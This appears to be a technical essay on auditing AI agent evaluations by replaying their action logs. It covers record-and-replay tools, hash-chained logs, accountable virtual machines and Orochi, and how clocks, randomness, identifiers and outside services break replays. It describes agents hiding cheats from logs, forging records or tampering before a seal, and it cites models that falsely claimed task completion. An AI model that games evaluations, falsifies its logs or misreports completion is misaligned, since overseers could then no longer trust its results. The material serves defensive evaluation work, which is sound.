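Their debugger also replays programs less strictly than rr. It makes threads carry out recorded events, such as system calls, in the original order, but lets them run freely on several cores in between. The program's outputs always match the original, although its internal steps may not. This suits grading better than an instruction-level match, since a grade usually depends on the end state and not on the order in which threads ran.

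Checking for errors early is also worth copying. O'Callahan and colleagues found that a small mistake in rr could slightly alter the replayed state without causing visible divergence until much later, which made the mistake very hard to trace. They therefore built many consistency checks into rr, and it can compare memory checksums from the recording and the replay at selected points. Shen and colleagues' comparison of fingerprints after every action serves the same purpose for an agent's log.

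### Recorders of clicks and touches

Testers of phone apps often want to repeat a user's actions on a new version. They record the touches once and replay them on a phone or emulator, where the app runs normally and computes its own results. RERAN (2013), one of the earliest such research tools for Android, saves touch events with their screen coordinates and timing, then sends them back to the device. An agent that operates a computer through the screen produces a very similar log.

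*Record and Replay for Android* (Lam, Wu and colleagues, 2017) tested how well record and replay works with real apps. The researchers, some of whom worked at Tencent, which makes the messaging app WeChat, asked more than 30 WeChat developers what they needed. They surveyed 13 tools but chose three for the experiment, partly because several of the others didn't work, weren't available or were extremely slow. They tried to record and replay 13 common tasks in Facebook, WeChat and a file manager, such as posting a message or sharing a photo.

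| Tool | Worked every time | Worked sometimes | Never worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| RERAN | 11 | 2 | 0 |
| appetizer | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| monkeyrunner | 8 | 1 | 4 |

Some failures came from the tools. For example, monkeyrunner couldn't record a long press, which four of the WeChat tasks required. Other failures came from the environment. One WeChat page sometimes took so long to load that appetizer sent the next touch too early, and the failures stopped when the researchers raised the delay between events to 30 seconds. In another task, Android had changed the order of the apps in its sharing menu, so RERAN touched the same spot as before and sent the photo to the wrong app.

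The menu order is an example of hidden starting state, since the phone looked ready for the replay and the log had no errors. The WeChat developers considered such state the most important problem for a tool to handle. Replaying a payment, for instance, depends on the account's balance, and sending a message may depend on whether two accounts are friends.

Replays on phones with a different screen resolution went much worse. None of the three tools completed any WeChat task. In a Facebook task, appetizer finished the steps on a larger phone but typed "Gest" instead of "Test". An evaluator who checked only that every action ran without an error would have missed the typo.

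The study is small, but a newer one found similar problems. In *Can You Mimic Me?*, Song, Mansur and colleagues (2025) tested four tools on 34 ordinary tasks, 90 bugs that don't crash the app and 31 that do. They first reproduced each case by hand, then tried up to three times to record it and replayed each recording five times. They had planned fewer replays, but added more because the same recording sometimes worked and sometimes didn't, which testers call flakiness. The table shows the share of cases that each tool failed to record or replay reliably.

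| Tool | Ordinary tasks | Bugs without a crash | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReplayKit | 0% | 14% | 29% |
| RERAN | 6% | 28% | 36% |
| V2S | 27% | 50% | 52% |
| SARA | 35% | 60% | 58% |
| All four | 17% | 38% | 44% |

A failure rate of 17% would be too high for detecting cheats. In the earlier example of 1,000 successful runs with 10 unlogged cheats, it would produce about 168 false alarms, so only about one failed replay in 18 would come from a cheat. But 17% is an average across tools that differed widely, and ReplayKit handled every ordinary task. The bugs are also a hard test, because they often involve unusual actions and an unstable app. Most commands in a terminal sandbox should be easier to replay than touches on a phone, though neither study tested this.

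The comparison between the tools isn't entirely fair. A different person used each tool, and the people using RERAN and SARA performed an action about every half second, while the other two waited about two seconds between actions. When Song and colleagues slowed down three of RERAN's failed cases, all three worked, and two of ReplayKit's successful cases failed out of three that they sped up.

An agent's model often takes several seconds to choose its next action, and an app can finish loading in the meantime. A replay without the model loses that pause unless the evaluator adds it back. *Towards Efficient Record and Replay* (2023), a study of nine ways of using WeChat, found that even a recorded delay can be too short when the network is slow or the screen takes longer to draw. It is safer to wait for a condition, such as the appearance of the next button, with a generous time limit.

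Other failures resulted from incomplete logs. The Android program that RERAN uses to read touches saves them in batches, so if the recording stops before a batch is full, the last touches never reach the log. Recordings that ended too early account for 9 of RERAN's 25 failures on the bugs without a crash. An agent's harness should therefore save each action as it happens, or an honest agent's log may be missing its last action.

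A recorder can also fail because it collects too much. Guo, Li and colleagues (2019) built SARA after the 2017 study found the existing tools inadequate for industry. SARA saves detailed information about the buttons and text fields on the screen so it can find them on other devices. Song and colleagues found that collecting this information could delay the recording until it stalled, and some apps crashed as soon as SARA started recording. In one case SARA inserted an extra movement into a touch, and the replay triggered a different crash from the original.

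An app can behave differently even when it receives exactly the same touches. Song and colleagues show this with Monkey, a Google tool that tests apps by sending them random touches. Monkey ignores the app's design when it chooses the touches, so the same random seed should produce the same sequence. They ran it twice with the same seed on each of 27 apps. The two runs found the same set of errors in seven apps and different sets in 14, and the other six gave no comparison. Longer pauses between touches didn't help much. Random touches probably push apps into stranger states than an agent would, but the result shows that a fixed seed doesn't guarantee the same behavior.

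Testers have ways to make replays fail less often, but an evaluator has to choose among them carefully. The WeChat developers preferred tools that find a button by its identifier, because coordinates stop working after the slightest change to the screen. Using identifiers would also have fixed the problem with the sharing menu. Song and colleagues suggest that a tool could retry an action that fails. Retrying is reasonable for opening a menu, but if the first touch on a "refund" button worked and only the confirmation was slow, a retry could issue a second refund that the agent never made.

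## Auditing an untrusted machine by replaying its log

Unlike programmers who record their own buggy program, an evaluator sometimes has reason to doubt the recording. An agent may be able to write to its own action log, or a company may submit logs in support of its own benchmark scores. Researchers who study distributed systems (groups of computers that cooperate over a network) have worked since the 2000s on a very similar problem, in which an auditor has to judge a machine that someone else controls, using a log that the machine itself supplies.

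The basic method is to replay the log on a trusted copy of the software and compare the outputs with those of the live run. This works only if someone other than the machine's owner has a record of the live outputs. Otherwise the owner can falsify both the log and the outputs so that they agree.

### Hash chains and signed receipts

*PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) deals with networks of computers that have different owners, such as a peer-to-peer email service. Each computer logs every message it sends or receives, and others, called witnesses, audit the log. The log is tamper-evident, meaning its owner can change it but can't hide the change.

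This relies on a hash function H for which nobody can feasibly find two pieces of data with the same hash. Entry number k in the log has a sequence number s(k), a type t(k) and some content c(k), and its hash also covers the hash of the entry before it:

h(k) = H(h(k−1) ‖ s(k) ‖ t(k) ‖ H(c(k)))

The bars mean the values are joined together. Suppose the computer that handles the shop's refunds has three entries in its log. The hashes below are invented, and real ones are much longer.

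| Entry | Original hash | After changing $50 to $5 | After deleting entry 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Look up order 5017 | 3fa | 3fa | 3fa |
| 2. Add $50 of store credit | 91c | 66e | – |
| 3. Refund $40 | d07 | a48 | 5b2 |

When the computer sends out the refund, it signs the pair (3, d07) with its private key and attaches it to the message. The auditor later asks for the log and recalculates the hashes. If the last hash is a48 or 5b2 rather than d07, the log is not the one the computer signed. The auditor would also detect a missing third entry, because the signed pair proves that it existed.

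The chain would be useless if nobody else had the value d07, because the owner could change the second entry, recalculate everything after it and present a consistent new log.

PeerReview therefore makes computers exchange signed hashes with every message. The sender attaches one that covers its "sent" entry, and the receiver replies with one that covers its "received" entry. Neither can later leave the message out of its log. The receiver can't invent a message either, because its entry must include the sender's signature. A computer might still keep two logs and show a different one to each partner. To catch this, the witnesses collect the signed hashes from both partners and ask the computer for a single chain that contains them all.

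Together these rules guarantee that a log includes every message exchanged with an honest computer. The log may still omit messages between two dishonest computers, or events that never lead to a message.

To audit a machine, a witness starts a reference copy of its software from a saved state, feeds it the logged inputs and compares its outputs with the logged ones. As in the earlier proof, the software has to be deterministic. A network file server was not, partly because its file system chose at random where to put data on the disk. Haeberlen and colleagues had to change 467 lines of the Linux kernel to remove this and other sources of nondeterminism.

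In a test of PeerReview, three members of the email service falsely denied that they held a stored object. The witnesses exposed all three after their first false reply. Members that have to audit one another have less capacity for their own work, though. File servers with two witnesses each could handle only about a third of their normal load, since every server was also replaying the work of two others. An evaluator with separate machines for replay wouldn't slow down the live run in this way.

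The PeerReview paper also describes what replay can't check. A weather station may report a light breeze as a heavy gale, and replaying its software on the false reading will give the same false report. If a storage network lets users choose how much space to contribute, a user who chooses zero has broken no rule. Similarly, when an agent finds a loophole in its task, its log can be complete and its replay perfect, but someone still has to decide whether the loophole was allowed.

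### A cheating test with a whole computer

Adding PeerReview to a program requires changing its source code. In 2010, Haeberlen and colleagues avoided this by recording an entire virtual machine, which they called an accountable virtual machine (its handling of timer interrupts and disk reads is described earlier). They tested it on Counterstrike, a multiplayer shooting game for which many cheats were already available.

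The players first agree on a disk image with Windows and the game installed. Each player runs the image and records a log, and any other player can replay that log on a trusted copy of the image. Suppose Bob has altered the recorder on his computer. The other players hold signed records of the messages his machine sent during the game, so he needs a log that makes the unmodified game send exactly those messages. If no input could make the game send them, no log will pass the audit.

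The researchers downloaded 26 cheats from discussion forums and concluded that replay would detect all of them. Each cheat had to be installed inside the virtual machine, so the live run used different code from the trusted image and the replay would diverge. A determined cheater could rebuild up to 22 of them to avoid detection, for example by feeding in false mouse movements from outside the virtual machine. Replay would detect at least four however they were built. One of these gives a player unlimited ammunition, and no inputs can make the unmodified game fire more shots than the player has.

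The researchers got the figure of 26 by examining the cheats. They ran only four, chosen because those didn't need a graphics library that the virtual machine lacked. The audit caught the cheater every time, and every honest player passed. That's encouraging, but it is far too few games to measure how often an honest player would fail the audit.

| Cost of auditing Counterstrike | Measurement |
|---|---|
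| Log size | 8 MB per minute, or 148 MB per hour after compression |
| Frame rate | 137 per second, down from 158 without recording |
| Network traffic from the machine hosting the game | 216 kilobits per second, up from 22 |
| Replay time | 33 minutes for a log that covers 37 minutes |

Most of the drop in frame rate came from ordinary recording, and more than 70% of the log was information that any replay would need. The signatures and hashes added fairly little, except to network traffic, where they were large relative to the game's tiny packets. With its normal limit on frame rate, the game read the clock over and over while waiting between frames, which made the log grow 18 times as fast until the researchers slowed the repeated reads.

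The good result against cheats depends on the agreed image not letting players install software. Otherwise, a player could download a cheat during the game, and the replay would install it again without diverging from the log. Most agent evaluations couldn't adopt this rule because a coding agent usually needs to install software to do its job, so this kind of audit would repeat any logged tampering.

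An auditor may be tempted to replay only parts of a long recording. Accountable virtual machines allow this by saving the machine's state every few minutes, so that the auditor can start from any saved state. But a cheat in an unchecked part may change the state permanently, and later parts will then replay correctly from the changed state. An evaluator who wants to know how an agent reached its result should therefore start from the clean environment, even if starting from a saved state halfway through would be quicker.

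### When only the server knows the order of events

A server that handles many requests at once is harder to audit, because the right response to one request may depend on which other request reached the database first. That order is visible only on the server. *The Efficient Server Audit Problem, Deduplicated Re-execution, and the Web* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2017) presents Orochi, a system built to audit such servers.

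In the main example, a company runs an internal web application on a rented cloud server. A device at the edge of the company's network records every request and response, and the auditor trusts this record. The server also reports what it did internally, and the auditor needs these reports but doesn't trust them.

The auditor can't feed the database values recorded in the server's log into the replay without checking them. If a customer's store credit is $10 but the log records a read of $60, the replay will confirm a false response of $60. An evaluator shouldn't reuse an agent's recorded test results for the same reason.

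In Orochi, the server instead provides a list of operations on each piece of shared data. The list includes the values written but not the values read. When the replay reaches a read, the auditor uses the value from the most recent earlier write on the list. When it reaches a write, the auditor checks that the program produces the listed value. To justify $60, the server would have to list a write of $60, and some request in the trusted record would have to produce that write when the auditor runs it. The auditor sometimes uses a written value before checking the write, which is safe because a single failed check rejects the whole audit.

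The order of the list can still be false. Tan and colleagues give an example with two values, A and B, which both start at 0:

- Request 1 sets A to 1, then returns B.
- Request 2 sets B to 1, then returns A.

If the requests overlap, they can't both return 0. Request 1 would have to read B before request 2 set it, and request 2 would have to read A before request 1 set it. But request 1 sets A before it reads B, and request 2 sets B before it reads A, so every event would have to come before itself. A server could still write lists that put each read before the write to the same value, and those lists would pass a check of only the reads and writes.

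Suppose request 1 finished before request 2 arrived. Request 1 must return 0, because nothing had set B yet. A dishonest server could return 1 and supply lists in which request 2 ran first. These lists are consistent with each other, but they contradict the times in the company's trusted record.

Orochi catches both cases by drawing a graph of all the requests, operations and responses, with an arrow from each event to the ones that must come after it. The arrows come from the program, the server's lists and the trusted record. If they form a loop, no order of events can satisfy them all, and the auditor rejects the server's account.

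An evaluator could use the same test for an agent that makes several tool calls at once. The harness records when it sent each call and when the result came back. If a report from inside the sandbox gives the order in which the calls took effect, the evaluator can check it against those times before relying on it.

Such checks are easy to get wrong. Tan and colleagues found errors in their own earlier designs only when they tried to prove them correct. Tzialla (2024), whose work partly responded to Orochi's limits, warns that methods that seem right can still accept a false execution.

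Orochi is also faster than running every request again, because it groups requests that take the same path through the program and carries out their shared steps once. Tan and colleagues measured it on a wiki, a discussion forum and a site for reviewing conference papers.

| Application | Reduction in auditing work | Extra processor time on the server | Loss of server capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
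| MediaWiki | 10.9 times | 4.7% | 11.1% |
| phpBB | 5.6 times | 8.6% | 13.0% |
| HotCRP | 6.2 times | 5.9% | 17.8% |

The comparison probably understates Orochi's advantage, since it assumes that plain re-execution would need no more processor time than the original server did. Auditing agents this way is unlikely to bring the same gain, because the wiki's 20,000 requests followed only 527 different paths, whereas two agent runs on the same task can easily consist of different commands. The auditor must also keep its own copy of the database, much as replaying an agent's actions requires keeping a clean environment.

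The server still has some freedom under this scheme. Orochi has to accept the server's reported clock readings as long as they look plausible, for example if time never runs backwards. A server running a lottery could hold back its responses, draw the random number, and then arrange the order of requests so that a chosen entrant wins.

### A second checker that shares no code

In an accountable virtual machine, the auditor runs the same software as the machine under audit. If that software has a bug, the replay repeats it and the audit passes. One way to reduce this risk is to write a second program for the audit.

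*Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that use unreliable business services. An agent might ask a service to create an invoice and get no reply before the time limit. The request may have failed, may have worked, or may still take effect later, so repeating it could create a second invoice.

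The team simulated such services in JavaScript. A separate checker, written in Python, takes the actions the agent performed and the hidden outcome that the simulation assigned to each request. It uses these to work out which effects occurred, what the agent should have seen, how much the run cost and whether the task is complete. In tests, it rejected records with a forged completion, altered costs or a missing late effect.

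The checker keeps applying the effects of accepted requests after the agent has finished, so it would count a refund that went through a minute after the call timed out and the agent stopped.

In the main experiment, two language models produced 116 runs, and all 116 passed the replay. A pass meant that the record of the run was accurate, and a separate check covered completion. Only 39 of the runs ended with a completion that the available evidence could support. The models wrongly proposed completion 294 times, sometimes more than once in a run.

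The test was easy for replay because the simulated services followed known rules and the checker was given the hidden outcomes. With a real payment company, an evaluator would have to ask whether the timed-out refund went through. Zhu and colleagues also note that both programs follow the same written specification, so both could miss a mistake in it. A second program may also differ from the first in some harmless way, and Tan and colleagues note that an auditor with a different version of the software could wrongly reject an honest server.

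### What a seal leaves open

*NovaFabric*, whose replay mode is described earlier, also applies tamper-evident logging to agents. It saves each run as a directory of files. If the user chooses to seal the run, it signs a list of the files' hashes, so any later edit to a file breaks the seal. It can also add a timestamp from an outside service and an entry in an append-only log of seals.

A valid signature shows that the signer had the key, but not who the signer was. A correctly formed timestamp can still be worthless, because anyone can set up a timestamp service and sign whatever time they choose. NovaFabric's verifier therefore reports separately whether the record is intact and whether there is a reason to trust the signer and the time.

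None of this covers what happened before the seal. NovaFabric captures many calls with hooks, pieces of code it inserts into the agent's own program. That program can also write to the directory that NovaFabric will later seal. If NovaFabric finds any links or special files there when the program exits, it removes them and marks the record as tampered with. This protects against some serious tricks, such as a planted link that in older versions could make NovaFabric overwrite a file somewhere else. But it would not catch a false line in an ordinary log file, and the seal would then protect that line.

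Entries can also go missing by accident. If the recorder fails, NovaFabric lets the agent carry on and notes the failure in a separate file. This is sensible for a business that needs its agent to keep working. An evaluator would usually prefer to stop the run, because the agent could make changes that the log doesn't show.

A seal can't solve this because it shows only that nobody has changed the record since someone sealed it, not that the record was complete or true at that moment. If the $50 credit in the three-entry chain had never been logged, the log would have two entries, with correct hashes and a correct signature. The false records in Dai and colleagues' experiment passed verification for the same reason.

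A replay can check some of what the seal can't. In NovaFabric's strictest form of replay, the run stops if the program makes a model or tool call with no matching record. The replay also fails if a recorded response is unused at the end, which would show that the replay did less than the live run. *NovaFabric* describes these rules but reports no new experiments, so it doesn't show how often honest runs would break them.

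### Where to capture the log

PeerReview can guarantee a complete record of messages because the other party to each message has a signed receipt. An agent's actions also involve another party, which is whatever carries them out. That party should write the log and store it where the agent can't write to it.

A harness outside the sandbox, such as Inspect, should save each shell command or other tool call before sending it and add the result when it returns.

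The harness still can't monitor what a running script does. If the script contacts the shop's database directly, a network gateway outside the sandbox can record that connection, provided the sandbox has no other way out. The database can also keep its own list of writes. In the refund example, that list would have shown when the extra $50 arrived and which connection it came from, and the evaluator could have looked for a matching tool call.

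The log doesn't need an entry for every purely internal event, such as a script changing a local file, because the replay will run the script again. Recordings made inside the sandbox can still help explain a divergence, but the evaluator should treat them as Orochi treats the server's reports, and use them only where something outside the agent's control can confirm them.

If the harness keeps the log, a hash chain can protect the older entries. After each entry, the harness sends the latest hash to a separate machine. Someone who breaks into the harness later can still falsify new entries, but if they change old ones, the chain will no longer match the saved hashes.

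All this assumes that the evaluator runs the harness. If a company runs its own agent and sends the log to a public leaderboard, the company being audited also controls the harness, so keeping the harness outside the sandbox is no longer enough. The organizers would need to run the tools themselves, or at least run a gateway that every tool call must pass through. Tan and colleagues' company did the equivalent by putting the recording device on its own network rather than on the rented server.

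## Controlling clocks, randomness, outside services and hidden state

When a complete and accurate log fails to replay, the cause is usually an input that nobody recognized as one. Meta (2022), which built Hermit to make programs repeatable, notes that the result of a software test with no apparent input can still depend on random numbers, network responses and the order in which threads run. The commands in an agent's log have hidden inputs too. An evaluator can hold such an input fixed in both runs, record it and supply it again during replay, or let it differ and correct for the difference. Tools like rr deal with thread order, but clocks, random numbers, outside services and leftover state can break a replay of even ordinary commands.

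### Clocks

Suppose the shop accepts returns for 30 days after delivery. The lamp arrived on 1 March, and the agent refunds it on 30 March. When the evaluator replays the log on 2 April, the refund tool rejects the refund because the return window has closed. The replayed state therefore fails the check that the live state passed, which is the same result a faked refund would produce. The same problem occurs if a logged command contains a login token that expires after an hour.

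The simplest fix is to freeze the clock at the time of the live run. On Linux, libfaketime (2022) can do this for a single program by intercepting its requests for the time and returning a date the user chooses. With the clock frozen at 30 March, the refund tool accepts the return.

A frozen clock breaks anything that measures elapsed time, though. A mail program set to check for messages every five minutes will never check, because the clock never advances. A script with a 30-second timeout may wait forever, and a speed test may report that 1,000 requests took no time. Debian's manual for the tool warns that freezing the clock is usually not what the user wants.

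It's usually better to shift the clock so that it starts at the live run's date and then advances normally. With libfaketime, however, each new process goes back to the starting date by default, and an agent's shell starts a new process for most commands. A command that prints the time could therefore give the same answer an hour later, unless the evaluator turns this resetting off.

Because a replay skips the model's pauses, a shifted clock can also fall behind the live one. Suppose the agent's login token lasted 30 minutes. At minute 40 it tried to add $50 of store credit, got an error because the token had expired, logged in again and repeated the request. The replay reaches the first request at minute 4, while the token is still valid, so both requests succeed and the customer gets $100 instead of $50.

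To prevent this, the evaluator can set the clock to each action's recorded time before running the action. libfaketime can read the time setting from a file that the evaluator edits during the replay. By default it caches the setting for up to ten seconds, so the evaluator also has to turn off caching.

Playwright, a tool for automated browser tests, has two ways to handle timers that come due when the clock is moved forward. One method in Playwright's *Clock* advances the time and fires every timer along the way. A second jumps to the chosen time and fires each due timer at most once, which gem.sh's *class Playwright::Clock* compares to closing a laptop and reopening it later. If a page refreshes its prices every minute, a ten-minute jump causes ten refreshes with the first method and one with the second. An agent's browser normally stays open while the model is thinking, so firing every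 timer is closer to the live run.

Supplying recorded clock readings, as rr does, reproduces the live times exactly. When the replay reruns whole commands, however, this works only if the program reads the clock the same number of times as in the live run. A loop that checks the time until a server is ready might read the clock 40 times in the live run and 300 in the replay, so the recording would run out.

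Another option is to tie the time to the program's activity. libfaketime can advance the clock by a fixed amount each time the program reads it, and Hermit makes the time depend only on the program's progress. Repeated runs then get the same times, but those times don't measure how long the work took.

| Method | Return windows and tokens | Timeouts | Speed measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze the clock | Work, but nothing ever expires | May never end | Everything seems instant |
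| Shift the clock | Work if the clock also covers the model's pauses | Work | Real, with normal variation |
| Supply recorded readings | Work | Work if the program makes the same number of readings | Repeat the live figure, even if it was false |
| Tie time to activity | Work if the starting date is right | Repeatable, but not in real seconds | Meaningless |

If the task was to make a program faster, the evaluator has to time it with a real clock. Reusing recorded clock readings would confirm a false speed, just as reusing a recorded test result would confirm a false score.

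Setting the sandbox clock back to the time of the recording can cause certificate errors when the replay contacts a live website. A certificate has a start date as well as an end date, so a replay set to March will reject one that the site obtained in June. Changing the sandbox clock also doesn't keep recorded login tokens from expiring, because the server checks them against its own clock, unless the evaluator controls the server too.

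A computer also has several clocks that have to agree. Google's Fuchsia operating system has a testing tool that always advances two of its clocks together to keep the system consistent. According to the documentation for the libfaketime library, Java programs usually hang unless the user leaves the monotonic clock alone. Go programs often bypass the library, so they would get the date 2 April while the rest of the sandbox gets 30 March. A program can also be designed to detect libfaketime and not work with it. Setting the clock of a whole virtual machine avoids most of these gaps, but it requires running one.

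### Random numbers and generated identifiers

Suppose a script picks 100 orders at random for the agent to check, and the agent corrects three of them. In the replay, the script picks different orders, and the corrections may fail because those three aren't in the new sample. A fixed seed solves this by making the random generator produce the same sequence each time. Hermit can set one seed for all the randomness a program requests from the operating system, whatever language the program uses.

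A seed fixes the sequence of random numbers but not which program gets which number. If a background process requests one extra number during the replay, every later request gets the number after the one it got in the recording. Encryption needs different handling because its keys must be unpredictable. *Reproducible Containers* (Navarro Leija, Shiptoski and colleagues, 2020) describes DetTrace, a container that makes ordinary Linux programs repeatable. DetTrace can give real randomness to programs that need it and save the values for later.

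Random behavior can also appear in programs that don't seem to use random numbers. Python normally randomizes the hashes of text strings each time it starts, so a program that prints a set of names may print them in a different order on each run. The order of files in a folder listing can also vary, so if an agent's command deletes the first file in an unsorted listing, the replay might delete the wrong one. Python has a setting that keeps these hashes the same between runs, and DetTrace sorts the files in a folder by name before passing the list to a program.

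Controlling one input can interfere with another. For example, some unique identifiers are partly made from the current time. In python-libfaketime, which lets Python programs use libfaketime, generating several of these identifiers under a fake clock could make a program hang, so the developers had to switch off the system library that produced them.

Identifiers cause the most trouble when later actions refer to them. Suppose the agent opens a repair ticket, the shop's software numbers it 8841, and the agent assigns ticket 8841 to a colleague named Dana. During the replay, the software numbers the new ticket 9120. The logged assignment still refers to 8841, so it fails or, worse, changes somebody else's ticket.

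The evaluator can keep a table that translates old identifiers into new ones:

| Logged action | Recorded result | Action in the replay | New result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a ticket for order 5017 | Ticket 8841 | Open a ticket for order 5017 | Ticket 9120 |
| Assign ticket 8841 to Dana | Assigned | Assign ticket 9120 to Dana | Assigned |
| Add a note to ticket 8841 | Saved | Add a note to ticket 9120 | Saved |

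When the first action finishes, the replay tool compares the two results and stores the pair 8841 → 9120. It then replaces 8841 with 9120 in each later action before running it. Order 5017 needs no translation because it already existed in the starting state. Before comparing the two end states, the tool translates the new identifiers back to the recorded ones, because otherwise every ticket would appear to differ.

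Replacing the number everywhere would be unsafe, since 8841 might also be a price or part of a phone number. If each tool declares which arguments are identifiers, the number can be safely replaced in only those arguments. Shell commands are harder because an identifier can appear anywhere in the text, even inside a file name. If the agent opens two tickets at once, the replay tool also has to match them by their contents, since the replies may arrive in the opposite order.

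DetTrace applies this kind of mapping to the numbers Linux uses to identify files. Programs compare these numbers to check whether two names refer to the same file, so giving every file the same number would break those programs. DetTrace gives each file a repeatable number and keeps a table linking it to the real one. Linux may reuse a deleted file's number, so DetTrace has to detect new files and give them new entries. An evaluator's table would also need a new entry whenever a service reuses an identifier for a new object.

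Sometimes the evaluator can make the identifiers repeat, which is simpler. If the log contains a command to stop process 4312, that number could belong to a different process during a replay on an ordinary machine. But Linux numbers the processes in a fresh container in sequence, so the numbers match if the container starts the same processes in the same order. An example in DetTrace's documentation shows that the names of temporary files can repeat too.

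The mapping can also reveal gaps in the log. If an action uses an identifier that appears neither in the starting state nor in any earlier result, the agent must have got it from somewhere else. It may have guessed the next number in a sequence, or a script may have written the number to a file that the agent read without the log recording it. An evaluator should look at these cases before replacing any identifiers.

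### Outside services

Web services change between the live run and the replay. If an agent converts a price from euros to dollars on Monday, a replay on Thursday that requests the live exchange rate will probably produce a different total. The evaluator can instead return Monday's recorded response or run a local substitute service with its own data.

Khatchadourian (2026) makes a similar distinction in *Replayable Financial Agents*, but uses "replay" to mean running the agent again with its model. In a live rerun, the agent calls live tools again, so a difference may come from the agent or from changed data. A controlled replay rules out changed data by using a frozen environment or a fixed rule for answering tool calls. Khatchadourian adds that sending a seed to a remote service doesn't guarantee that the service will repeat its output.

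A list of saved responses is often not enough, because the requests may change. In one of Khatchadourian's tests, Claude Sonnet 4 worked on fifty data problems three times each. The model reached the same decision all three times on 84% of them, but used the same tools in the same order on only 26%. Replaying saved responses in their original order would therefore have returned the wrong ones in most cases. A replay from an action log avoids most of this problem because it makes the same tool calls every time. But a script the agent wrote may still send different requests, for example if it retries after a slow response.

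#### Matching a request to its recorded response

The replay tool has to decide which saved response belongs to each new request. *The Log is the Agent* describes matching language model calls by a hash of the whole request, including the instructions, the model's name and the list of tools, so any change to the request prevents a match. This guards against returning the wrong saved response, but a request that includes the current time will never match unless the evaluator also controls the clock.

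A looser rule ignores some parts of the request. Khatchadourian argues that the evaluator should choose these parts deliberately, since field order may not matter but a changed account number usually does. If the rule ignored account numbers, a request for one customer's balance could return another customer's balance, and the replay would continue without an error.

When no recorded response matches a request, the replay can stop, return an error or send the request to the real service. *The Log is the Agent* describes two replay modes. Permissive replay, the default when someone loads a saved run, uses recorded responses where they match and makes new calls where they don't. Strict replay runs the agent's code again, compares each new event with the recorded one, and stops at the first difference.

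Developers also use the strict mode to find code that breaks the system's rules. The rules require code to take the time from the log and new identifiers from the system's own generator, but nothing enforces them while the agent is running. Code that reads the real clock can pass a permissive replay but fail a strict one.

*The Log is the Agent* treats a successful strict replay as proof that the run is reproducible. That seems a little too strong, because code that behaves differently after noon would pass if both runs were in the morning. Still, strict replay is the better choice for checking an agent's result. A permissive replay could fetch today's exchange rate and continue, so the evaluator would be checking a mixture of two runs. An unmatched request should stop the replay, and the evaluator should record that the run couldn't be replayed, not that the agent failed.

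#### Payments and emails

Some requests are harmful to repeat. If the refund tool sends money through a real payment company, replaying the log sends the customer another $40. A repeated email is less expensive but can't be taken back.

Returning the recorded receipt prevents the second payment but, like any stored reply, leaves no refund for the grader to find. A local stand-in solves both problems by accepting the request and adding the refund to its own database without moving money. For emails, the dummy mailbox from the refund example is enough. But the stand-in has to enforce the real service's important rules. If the real service rejects refunds larger than the original payment and the stand-in accepts them, the grader could approve a result that was impossible in the live run.

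Many payment services let a client attach a unique key to each request. If the same key arrives again, the service returns the earlier result and doesn't pay twice. *Open Pareto-frontier 35B Intelligence for Co-work* (Accio Team, 2026) uses stable identifiers for a similar purpose, so that retrying after a network failure doesn't duplicate an action. These keys are useful during a live run, but they're poor protection for a replay weeks later, because the service may have deleted the old key or the script may generate a new one. It's much safer to remove the real passwords and payment credentials from the replay environment and block its access to the internet.

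#### Replaying some calls and running others

An evaluator can combine recorded and live calls in one replay. Chawla and Koul (2026) built *Chronicle*, a tool that does this for developers who want to test a repair. The developer marks the points where the agent calls a model, calls a tool or chooses its next step, and Chronicle saves the input and output at each one. During a replay, the developer chooses which points run live and which return their saved output.

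In one of Chawla and Koul's examples, a customer asks for a trade worth about $1,000, but the trading tool treats the figure as 1,000 shares and sells about $190,000 worth. The developer adds a limit to the tool. Chronicle then supplies the model's original request from the recording and runs the new version of the tool, which blocks the trade. If Chronicle also supplied the tool's recorded output, the test would still show the oversized trade whatever the developer changed.

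To measure this difference, Chawla and Koul made 192 small changes to the repaired tools in six such examples. Tests that ran the tools live detected 51 of the changes, while tests that supplied every output from the recording detected none. The 141 changes that the live tests missed weren't dangerous in these examples, because 110 made no difference to the recorded case and 31 changed only details that the test ignored. For an evaluator, the failure of the recorded-output tests is the more useful result, because it quantifies the earlier warning about replays that reuse recorded tool outputs.

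Chronicle added 23 microseconds to each recorded call, which is negligible because calls to a small real model took about three seconds. Full replay reproduced the recorded runs in all 20 repetitions, but this was an easy test because the six agents had only three steps each and used simple deterministic code instead of a model. The result shows that Chronicle returns what it saved, but it doesn't show that Chronicle can reproduce a long run in a changing environment.

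Chronicle matches calls by name and count, so the second call to a tool gets that tool's second saved output. If the agent makes one call too many or too few, the replay stops. Chronicle doesn't detect reordered calls if the counts stay the same. For example, if the recorded run looked up Ann's balance before Bob's and a new version of the code reversed the order, each lookup would get the other person's balance. Chawla and Koul suggest adding a check on call order, which the version they tested lacked.

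A saved output can also be wrong if it depended on something outside the saved input, such as a clock or a database. If the agent found five lamps in stock and the repaired code sells two before making that check, the recording still returns five when only three are left. Guo and colleagues warn against mixing recorded and real operations in this way. Running the stock check against a live, fresh copy of the database fixes this. Chawla and Koul also advise running destructive tools only in a sandbox.

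### Hidden state in the sandbox

Agents often install software during a task. Suppose an agent installs a charting library on Monday without naming a version, and gets version 3. In a replay on Thursday, the same command installs version 4, which no longer has a function that the agent's script uses. The replay fails even though the log is complete, because the public package index has changed.

Naming the library's version may not be enough, because the library can install other packages whose versions also change. The evaluator should save the exact package files from the live run, or use a private copy of the package index from that day. For their experiments, Navarro Leija and colleagues installed packages from a copy on disk, then duplicated the prepared file system so that each pair of runs started from the same files. The evaluator should also save the exact container image and identify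 it by its hash, because a label such as "latest" may refer to a different image next week.

When an agent sets an environment variable, a setting that a shell passes to the programs it starts, later commands in the same terminal can use it. A replay that opens a new terminal for each command loses the setting, even though the log contains it. Keeping each terminal open for as long as it was open in the live run prevents this.

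Background processes left running can cause the grader to pass a bad result. Suppose an earlier replay left a working web server running. In the new replay, the agent's server fails to start because the old one occupies its network port. The grader then sends its request to that port, gets a correct page from the old server and passes the run.

Tools that control a replay can themselves leave state behind. For example, killing a program that uses libfaketime may leave files in shared memory, which cause an error when a later process gets the same process ID. An evaluator can avoid these problems by destroying the whole sandbox after each replay, which is easier than cleaning it.

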